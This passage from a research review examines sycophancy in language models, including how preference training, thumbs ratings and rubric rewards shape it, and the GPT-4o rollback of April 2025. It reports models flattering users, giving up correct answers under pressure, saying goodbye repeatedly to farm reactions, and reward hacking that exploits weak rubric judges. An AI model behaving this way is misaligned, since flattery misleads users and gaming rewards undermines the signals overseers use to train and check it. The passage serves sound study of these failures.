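There is less evidence from training runs. Shapira and colleagues compared one model before and after reinforcement learning and found it more sycophantic afterwards. Earlier, Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects with the Claude 2 reward model. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to what users liked and to repeat their mistakes about who wrote a poem, but best-of-N selection with the same reward model reduced the repetition of such mistakes. These mixed effects are consistent with the theorem,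 because the covariance depends on the starting model and the prompts as well as on the reward.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, using AI judges instead of human raters. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they trained one copy of a small model with a judge that rewarded the value and another with a judge that rewarded its opposite. After 10 training steps, the copies trained to express the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than the copies trained to express the opposites. The difference grew to 1.66 points after 500 steps and 2.95 points after 1,000 steps, at which point it was positive for all 20 values. The theorem predicts this growth, but the effect is small given that the values were chosen to produce it.

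### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to cancel the amplification by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(A) = r(A) - \lambda\,g(A), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\tau}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average weight of the agreeing responses and $m_0$ is the average weight of the corrections. The penalty is zero if $m_1$ is no larger than $m_0$. In the first example, $m_1/m_0$ is $e$ and the tilt strength is 1, so $\lambda$ is 1. The penalty cancels the extra unit of reward, so the share of agreeing responses stays at its starting 20%.

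They prove that, of all the policies that avoid an increase, this one is closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The relative probabilities of responses within the agreeing group, and within the correcting group, don't change, so the model keeps what it has learned from the ratings about tone or clarity. Calculating a separate $\lambda$ for every prompt would take too much computation, so they also derive a version with one penalty for all prompts, which prevents an increase only on average.

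The method requires a way to detect agreement and a way to identify false beliefs, since a penalty on all agreement would also penalize the model for confirming a user's correct beliefs. Agreement is hard to detect because a response can endorse a belief by omission, and a neutral reply can resemble a soft endorsement. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

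Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-N selection. That is encouraging, but best-of-N can only choose among responses the model already gives, while training can produce new ones. A test in training should measure more than agreement, since penalties on length have had side effects.

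### Why raters might choose the agreeing answer

The theorem takes the reward as given, so it leaves open why a rater would vote for the warm answer about sugar. The rater may value agreement, perhaps because it seems kinder to the parent, or may share the parent's belief. Or the rater may have no opinion, be unable to check, and pick the answer that sounds better.

These explanations would lead to different choices if the user's belief changed but the answers stayed the same. If the parent instead said that sugar has no effect on children, a rater who values agreement should switch to the answer that says so. A rater who shares the misconception should still prefer the answer that blames sugar, and one who can't check should still prefer the more persuasive answer. Asking raters beforehand what they believe about sugar would help distinguish the last two.

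The existing evidence is less direct. With the reservations already given, the 2023 regression and the Chatbot Arena votes on moral claims are consistent with raters liking agreement. Crowdworkers did worse on harder misconceptions, which is consistent with raters being unable to check the answers. But more people probably hold the harder misconceptions, so a liking for agreement could also explain that result.

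Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes matter most when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers, since that person's beliefs shape both. They haven't tested this, and the comparison between datasets doesn't settle it. Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts and strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral claims, as the conjecture predicts. Community Alignment's participants also started their own conversations, but they showed almost no preference for agreement overall and slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to invalid moral claims. This may be because few of the dataset's pairs contained one answer that agreed with the user and one that didn't. In about 70% of pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable.

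More time and better tools would help raters who can't check a response, and experts would help where ordinary raters share a mistake. Neither remedy would do much about raters who notice the error and still prefer the response that agrees with the user.

### Sycophancy before preference training

A model can also be sycophantic for reasons unrelated to its raters. Sharma and colleagues noticed that sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began. Yao, Parihar and colleagues traced it through 13 saved versions of open models from five families in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (October 2026). The versions ran from the base model, trained only to predict text, through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, to preference training and release.

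They gave the models multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability of each option. This let them measure how far a user's claim shifted a model's probabilities separately from how strongly the model had favoured its original answer. A model changes its answer only when the shift is larger than that answer's initial lead. For example, if a claim lowers the log-odds of the correct option by 2, a model that favoured it by 1 will switch and a model that favoured it by 5 won't, although the claim influenced both equally. Later training multiplied the models' leads by between two and twenty, so released models changed their answers less often than base models when the claim came with the question, even though it influenced them no less.

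Yao and colleagues found that every base model already deferred to a claim in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to a stranger known to be unreliable. The tendency to give up an answer in conversation mostly appeared later in training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their correct answers, while released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held only weakly. In the Tülu 3 family, the version with only supervised fine-tuning gave way most, and preference training reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, the problem grew at every stage of training.

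Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, reach a somewhat different conclusion from 741 checkpoints in 30 model lineages. They planted a moral verdict in the model's first answer and measured how often the model reversed it. In most lineages, models backed down even before any fine-tuning. The OLMo 3 results suggest that the conclusions differ partly because some recent base models have, in effect, already had a little of the training that used to come after pretraining. When OLMo 3's developers mixed instruction-style data into the later part of pretraining, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a reversal by 59 points, up from 24. This can't be the whole explanation, because another family, K2-Horizon, already backed down at its first available checkpoint.

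Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to measure sycophancy in three open models after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, every model had at least 92% of its final sycophancy score. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The preference data did lean towards agreement, as the chosen responses activated an internal representation of sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones in all three model families. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples during supervised fine-tuning, and those examples activated the representation about as strongly.

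This doesn't rule out an influence from raters. Other language models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had been through preference training, so earlier raters' choices may have affected the new models through that data. All three models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Earlier training and biased ratings can both contribute to a model's sycophancy. In the worked example, earlier training determines that the model starts with 20% agreement, and the ratings determine whether that becomes 40% or 10%. A sycophantic model is therefore weak evidence that its raters liked agreement, and a stable average is weak evidence that the ratings had no effect. Huang and Cai found that preference training often changed the overall rate of backing down only modestly, but that the questions on which a released model backed down most were largely settled by the end of that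 stage. Models trained differently from the same base backed down on different questions.

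## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, and users quickly complained. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the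 problem quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### How the reward changed

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI scores each response with several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It also included changes to memory and fresher data, among other things. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

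A small example shows how changes that seem harmless separately can do this. Suppose the main signal scores the warm, false answer about sugar 1 point lower than the curt, correct one, and the thumbs signal scores it 2 points higher. A third signal, for an unrelated quality, scores the two equally. The three signals' weights add up to 1.

| Main signal | Thumbs | Unrelated signal | Warm answer's advantage |
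|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 |

The curt answer stays ahead with either addition alone, but the warm one moves ahead with both, and training can then amplify its small advantage. The numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights, and the changes to memory and data may have worked in some other way.

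### What a thumb leaves out

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating records even less than a choice between two answers. If the parent who asked about sugar gives the warm answer a thumbs up, the dataset gains only the conversation and the rating. The parent never saw the curt answer and gave no reason for the rating.

Whatever two answers share cancels out of a comparison, but not out of a single mark. In the notation used earlier, a simple model of a thumb is

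$$P(\text{thumbs up on } A) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(r(A) + c\big)$$

where $c$ covers the user's generosity, their mood and the subject of the conversation. Chen and colleagues could remove such effects from the PRISM ratings by comparing answers to the same prompt, but a thumb comes with no second answer.

Most users also never press either button, and those who do may be unusual. Suppose 10,000 people read each answer about sugar, and 60% of each group are satisfied. Satisfied readers press thumbs up 2% of the time for the warm answer and 1% of the time for the curt one, while dissatisfied readers of either press thumbs down 1% of the time. The warm answer gets 120 thumbs up and 40 down, or 75% approval, and the curt answer gets 60 up and 40 down, or 60%. The approval rates differ only because satisfied readers of the warm answer were more likely to press a button.

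In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested at Meta how much accuracy a reward model loses when it learns from ratings of single answers instead of paired comparisons. They took a public set of paired comparisons, randomly discarded one answer from each pair, and labelled the remaining answer as good or bad. The model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer in new pairs fell by only 3%. That is reassuring about the format, but the test left out the two problems that make real thumbs hard to interpret, because the labels came from raters who had seen both answers and every remaining answer had a label.

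### The release decision

Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which randomly assigns people to different versions of a product and compares the results. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These measures again applied to whole responses, and the test pooled them to assess the whole model, so they could not separate the appeal of its flattery from the appeal of its better memory or fresher information.

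The test was also a poor check on the training, because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users gave more thumbs up to flattering responses, flattery would raise both the training reward and the score on the test that was supposed to catch mistakes in that reward.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees, report that the winning version, known internally as HH, also made users more likely to come back daily. This complicates OpenAI's first diagnosis, because daily return is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the sycophantic version did better on it too. A reward based on returning users might therefore not have prevented the problem.

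OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good as well, but none of its deployment tests measured sycophancy. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding.

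### How much the thumbs explain

The accounts show that OpenAI added a thumbs reward, that the resulting model was sycophantic, and that the company's release tests missed this, but not how much of the sycophancy the reward caused. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each of the changes "may have played a part". It did not publish an ablation, an experiment that retrains a model without one ingredient to measure that ingredient's effect.

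A full ablation of the three changes that OpenAI names would need eight versions of the model, one for each combination. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own. But if the tests of individual changes didn't measure sycophancy either, one change could have caused most of the problem without anyone noticing.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal review reached a firmer conclusion, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, but they give no measurements. They also report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was itself sycophantic, and they quote chief executive Sam Altman as saying that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. The April changes therefore can't be the whole explanation. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could still have contributed to the earlier problem, because OpenAI's first account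 describes them as a regular part of how it teaches its models.

The closest published substitute for the missing ablation is an experiment at Meta. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on a reward for heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In an A/B test on Meta's chatbot, with at least a million prompts per version, users left Love reactions 9.7% more often when the weight was 0.1 than when it was 0. At 0.3 they left them 28% more often, an increase from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages.

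The models became more cheerful, though their answers were hardly any longer. They also learned to say goodbye more often, and the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% at the higher weight. Messages containing the word had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users often leave one at the end of a conversation. Sometimes the model repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was still typing. The users had presumably liked the conversations rather than the farewells, so the reward went to the wrong part.

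The average score from the helpfulness reward model fell from 1.53 to 1.28 at the higher weight, which corresponds to a win rate of roughly 44% against the original model. Han and colleagues also found that the Love reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. They didn't measure sycophancy, so the experiment supports OpenAI's general mechanism but doesn't show that it caused the April behaviour.

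### How people rate sycophantic answers

Experiments can vary a model's sycophancy without changing the rest of the model. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three such experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Participants rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality. After endorsing replies in the first and third experiments, they were also 13% more inclined to use the model again.

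One of the experiments separated the effects of endorsement and warmth, which ratings of whole responses usually confound. Half the replies in each group were friendly and human-like, and half were neutral and machine-like. The friendly style had no significant effect on quality ratings, while endorsement raised them in both styles. At least for advice about a dispute, people seem to give higher ratings for being told they were right, and not just for a pleasant manner.

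However, the study compared approving replies only with critical ones, so the result could reflect a dislike of being criticized as much as a liking for approval. The researchers left out a neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested five levels of reply, from critical to extremely sycophantic, for personal and work conflicts. Ratings rose from critical replies to neutral or affirmative ones, then fell for sycophantic and extremely sycophantic replies.

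Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found instead that ratings levelled off once a model was already agreeable. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. One version had no special instructions, one was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and two were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect and 0.64 points lower for satisfaction. The sycophantic versions were rated no higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users a great deal. Because the instructions changed both tone and agreement, the study can't show whether people disliked the different tone or the reduced agreement. It also measured accuracy on separate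 questions, so no participant knowingly chose a less accurate answer.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures parts of sycophancy separately. Trust in a chatbot rose with its perceived excitement (a correlation of about 0.25), fell with its perceived obsequiousness (−0.26 to −0.34) and had almost no relation to uncritical agreement. This last result appears to conflict with the experiments on disputes, but the scale records what people recognize as uncritical, and someone who thinks they were right may see a reply that agrees as simply correct. Cheng and colleagues' participants often called the endorsing chatbot "objective" or "honest".

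Thumbs ratings from real users also provide some evidence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort users' beliefs or values, or lead users to act against their values. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to do this received thumbs up more often than average. The data are observational, and these conversations may differ from others in their subjects and in who has them.

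### What the answers do to users

Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down too early for it to reflect what happens after the conversation. In the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who had talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. Of the participants who had read endorsing replies, 50% apologized or admitted fault in messages they wrote to the other person in the dispute, compared with 75% of the others. These are intentions and written messages, measured straight away, so it is unclear how long the effects last or whether they change what people do.

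Sycophantic responses can also impede learning even when they contain no false statements. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover the rule behind sequences of numbers. Of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it, nearly five times the share among those who used an ordinary GPT model. According to the paper, this was because the model offered examples that fitted the user's guess, which made the guess look better supported than it was.

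A lower rating does not guarantee a smaller effect either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that warnings changed what people thought of a sycophantic chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them. A developer who used ratings to judge whether such a warning worked would be misled.

### Later measurements at OpenAI

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase.

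For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI began to score sycophancy separately and used the score as a training reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores on conversations resembling real ChatGPT use. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users. The card doesn't specify whether the same grader produced the training reward and the test scores. If so, the test scores may overstate the improvement.

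Some users found GPT-5 cold. OpenAI responded by adding touches such as "Good question" and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to a statement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on its developer forum. Because it measured sycophancy separately, the company could at least try to restore the warmth without the sycophancy. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the whole response would not have shown whether it had succeeded.

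Naveed and Fain's study gives an independent measurement from November 2026. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini sided with the user's stated opinion 72–80% of the time on three sets of two-option questions, where 50% would be neutral. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to change its answers to factual questions, it ended up correct on 59.6% of them. Telling it to put accuracy first raised this to 81.9%, so the model could often give the right answer and stick to it. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's, which come from ordinary conversations and larger models. A model might rarely flatter users in everyday conversations and still give way when a user insists.

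## Scoring accuracy, helpfulness and other qualities separately

OpenAI scored sycophancy separately for GPT-5. Developers can go further and ask raters to score every response for accuracy, helpfulness, tone and other qualities. A rater who gives the warm answer about sugar 1 out of 5 for accuracy and 5 for tone records much of what a simple choice leaves out. But an accuracy score is useful only if it depends mostly on accuracy, and somebody still has to decide how much each score should count.

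### The halo effect

A general impression can change how people judge qualities that have little to do with it. Nisbett and Wilson demonstrated this in an experiment published in 1977. Students watched one of two filmed interviews with the same lecturer, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one film and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version tended to find his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version tended to find them irritating.

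He had the same accent in both films, so the students' opinion of it probably came from their opinion of him. They denied this, and those who had seen the cold film thought instead that his accent and looks had made them like him less.

Psychologists call this a halo effect, and it could affect ratings of AI responses too. In a simple model, the score a rater gives response $A$ for accuracy is

$$s_1(A) = x_1(A) + h\,r(A)$$

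where $x_1(A)$ is the response's actual accuracy, $r(A)$ is how much the rater likes it overall, and $h$ is the strength of the halo. If flattery adds 1 point to the rater's liking and $h$ is 0.3, flattery also adds 0.3 to the accuracy score. A reward model trained to predict these scores would learn to reward flattery as if it were accuracy, and more scores of the same kind would not correct it.

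### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how well people judge separate qualities of AI text. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten types of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A different group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. In a regression of the overall scores on the errors, refusals lowered the score most. Factual errors and inconsistency (misstating information from the request) lowered it much less.

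This may understate how much people care about facts. Crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 versus 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), and noisy measurement of an attribute usually shrinks its estimated weight.

The researchers also included responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant, but their facts were no less true, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked them as having more factual errors and self-contradictions, but not as more repetitive or more likely to refuse. Repetition and refusal are easy to see, so the halo seems to have affected only judgments of errors that take effort to check.

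A second experiment varied how assertive the text was. The models received hidden instructions to answer either in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or authoritatively and persuasively, as if they knew the topic well. Crowdworkers looked for errors in the responses, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

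| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Careful checking |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers checked carefully and found the most errors in assertive text, where crowdworkers found the fewest. If the researchers' checks are right, crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the true rate in cautious text but at less than a tenth of the true rate in assertive text. They missed these errors even though the instructions asked them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google and to judge each type of error separately.

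The exact figures are uncertain because the sample contained only about 60 responses for each kind of instruction, and each percentage in the last column is based on roughly 15 flawed responses or fewer. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may have made their errors easier to find. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for either problem to explain easily. Training a reward model on the crowdworkers' marks would teach it to rate confident text as accurate.

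Asking raters about separate qualities can also change their overall ratings. Hosking and colleagues also asked the crowdworkers who checked for errors to give an overall score. For almost every type of error, these overall scores were more strongly related to the errors than scores from people who rated only overall quality. A developer who adds questions about accuracy may therefore get overall ratings that depend more on accuracy. That could be an improvement, but it would make the ratings a poorer guide to how ordinary users would react.

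### Why helpful answers also score as correct

NVIDIA has published two datasets with separate scores, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used about 200 raters and has one score per attribute for each of 37,120 responses. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000 raters, at least three of whom scored each of 21,362 responses. The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness.

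| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In HelpSteer, the four attributes together explain 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its correlation with helpfulness), so the other three add almost nothing. Coherence correlated less with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer, probably because nearly all the HelpSteer2 responses were coherent (their average coherence score was 3.64).

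We can't tell from a correlation of 0.94 whether raters judged correctness and helpfulness separately. More correct answers may really be more helpful, since a wrong answer is seldom much use and weak models tend to be both less accurate and less helpful. The definitions also overlap. The HelpSteer guidelines define correctness as including all the pertinent facts without errors, and leaving out pertinent facts makes an answer less helpful. Or raters may have formed a general opinion of each response and given both scores to match, in which case the second score adds little information.

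Raters' mistakes about correctness are probably linked to their mistakes about helpfulness. After filtering, two raters' correctness scores agreed at about 0.79, and so did their helpfulness scores. If the published scores average three raters' scores, their reliability is about 0.92. That is also the highest correlation the two attributes could have if the mistakes were unrelated, and the observed correlation is slightly higher. This is a rough calculation, and a halo is only one possible cause of the link. A rater who overlooks a false claim can reasonably score the answer as both correct and helpful.

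*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tries to measure halo in essay marking more directly. It warns that raw correlations between traits mostly reflect real differences, since good writers tend to do well on everything. It therefore correlates only the parts of the scores that a statistical model of the essays and raters leaves unexplained. Among trained human raters, the raw correlations were between 0.54 and 0.74. The unexplained parts correlated at close to zero on one set of essays and at up to 0.26 on another, so most of the raw correlation was not halo. For AI judges, the correlation between the unexplained parts averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

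The most convincing test changes one quality, holds the others fixed and checks which scores change. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) did this with AI raters by telling them that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model. The endorsement shifted their judgments by 12 to 13 percentage points, although the business description was the same. Using a language model to score each attribute therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

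### Combining separate scores into one reward

Separate scores, even if nobody combines them, can reveal results that an overall ranking would hide. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, used AI judges to score models' step-by-step explanations on 12 attributes, then ranked the models on each attribute. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked above the generally stronger GPT-4 for arithmetic accuracy. Plausibility, defined as sounding right regardless of truth, was among the best predictors of people's choices, along with correctness and completeness.

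Training usually needs one number, however, and accurate scores for separate qualities don't determine how to combine them. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared two responses and all agreed that one was more hedged and the other more direct, but five preferred the direct response and two the hedged one.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that produces separate scores and then computes the weights for combining them. It starts from an existing reward model, which converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers. A final layer turns those numbers into 19 scores for attributes such as honesty, correctness, safety and the readability of code. The researchers fitted this layer to scores from eight datasets, including HelpSteer. Each response had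 scores for only some of the attributes, so they ignored the missing scores. Much of the data came from GPT-4 rather than people.

Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each one. A small second network then reads the prompt and assigns weights, which can't be negative and add up to 1. The final reward is

$$R(A) = \sum_i g_i\,\big(r_i(A) - \lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbosity}}(A)\big)$$

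where $r_i(A)$ is the predicted score for attribute $i$ and $g_i$ is its weight for this prompt. The researchers chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had zero correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset. With ordinary correlation, that value would be the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of verbosity, though they used a version based on ranks. Safety can then have a large weight for a dangerous request and a small one for a mathematics problem.

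Suppose only correctness and helpfulness have any weight in the sugar example. The curt answer scores 0.9 for correctness, 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.2 for verbosity, and the warm answer scores 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 for correctness and 0.3 for helpfulness, the corrected scores and rewards are:

| Answer | Correctness | Helpfulness | Reward with equal weights | Reward with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
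|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Warm | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

With the correction for verbosity, the curt answer scores higher than the warm one only if correctness has more than 25% of the weight. Without the correction, correctness would need more than 44%. At a weight of 30%, the model therefore learns to give the curt answer only with the correction.

The verbosity correction can remove credit for useful content, as adjusting a leaderboard for length can. It also guarantees zero correlation with verbosity only on the reference dataset, and a policy in training may write quite different responses.

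On RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark used for the LMArena reward model, ArmoRM picked the better response in 89.0% of pairs, compared with 83.6% for the Bradley-Terry model it was built on. ArmoRM did nearly as well as a reward model about 40 times its size. Some of the gain over the Bradley-Terry model could come from the extra data rather than the separate scores.

A developer can read the weights off the model but can't conclude that they are the raters' weights. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the network that assigns them on pairs from ten preference datasets, using the Bradley-Terry formula. This training fits the weights to choices between whole responses, and correctness and helpfulness may be confounded in those pairs.

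HelpSteer2 takes the simpler approach of fixing the weights at 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, and zero for complexity and verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues chose these values because they best separated the preferred from the rejected responses on RewardBench, so these weights also come from judgments of whole responses. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so changing the balance between them would make little difference to most responses' scores. It would matter most for responses that are helpful in some ways but wrong, like the warm answer.

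### Rubrics as rewards

A fixed list of attributes suits some prompts badly, since "correctness" means little for a poem. In 2025 and 2026, researchers increasingly used rubrics instead. A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular prompt, and a language model acting as judge decides which of them a response meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward as

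$$r(A) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(A)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j(A)$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. They set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. "Pitfall" criteria, which a response meets by avoiding a mistake, have a weight of 0.9.

A rubric for the sugar question might make it essential to explain that sugar doesn't cause hyperactivity, important to suggest ways to keep the child calm, and optional to acknowledge the parent's worry. The curt answer meets only the essential criterion and gets 1.0 out of 2.0, or 0.5. The warm answer meets the other two and also gets 0.5. An answer that did all three would get 1, so the rubric encourages a combination that neither answer offers. But the warm answer repeats the myth, and its reward is no lower than if it hadn't mentioned sugar. Adding a pitfall criterion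 for blaming sugar would lower the warm answer's reward to 0.34 and raise the curt answer's to 0.66.

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the rubrics, usually with access to a reference answer, and trained a small model on about 20,000 medical prompts. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. With their best method, the model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than when it was trained on a judge's direct scores from 1 to 10.

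In a smaller experiment, training on direct scores gave a HealthBench score of 23.9%. Letting the judge compare each response with a reference answer raised it to 31.7%, and using rubrics written from reference answers raised it to 35.9%. The reference answers therefore accounted for much of the gain over direct scoring. HealthBench itself uses rubrics, so it may favour models trained with them, although the rubric-trained models also did up to 7% better on a multiple-choice science test.

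The best method gave the judge the whole rubric and had it produce one overall score from 1 to 10, instead of using the formula above. This is again a rating of the whole response, but from a judge that has been given specific criteria. The developer no longer has to choose exact weights, but can't see which weights the judge used.

### How policies exploit rubrics

A policy can raise its rubric score by fooling the judge or by exploiting what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge, and checked the results with a panel of three stronger models from different companies.

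Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The judges made similar kinds of mistakes. They credited responses that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that a response never made, or accepted something on the same topic in place of the specific point.

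The other problem remained even with a better judge. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without them. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

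The content of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that something unwanted was absent. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of criteria for including things that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell slightly.

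The panel's dislike of long answers could have lowered its correctness scores through a halo effect. But the researchers also extracted the factual claims from the responses and found that both the total number of claims and the number of incorrect ones rose as the responses grew longer. They didn't test whether changing the balance of the rubrics would prevent this, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

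Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some of the rubric's criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a policy to specialize in satisfying a particular list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training. Dropout can't add a criterion that nobody wrote, so it seems better suited to keeping a policy from exploiting the judge than to fixing a rubric that omits something important.

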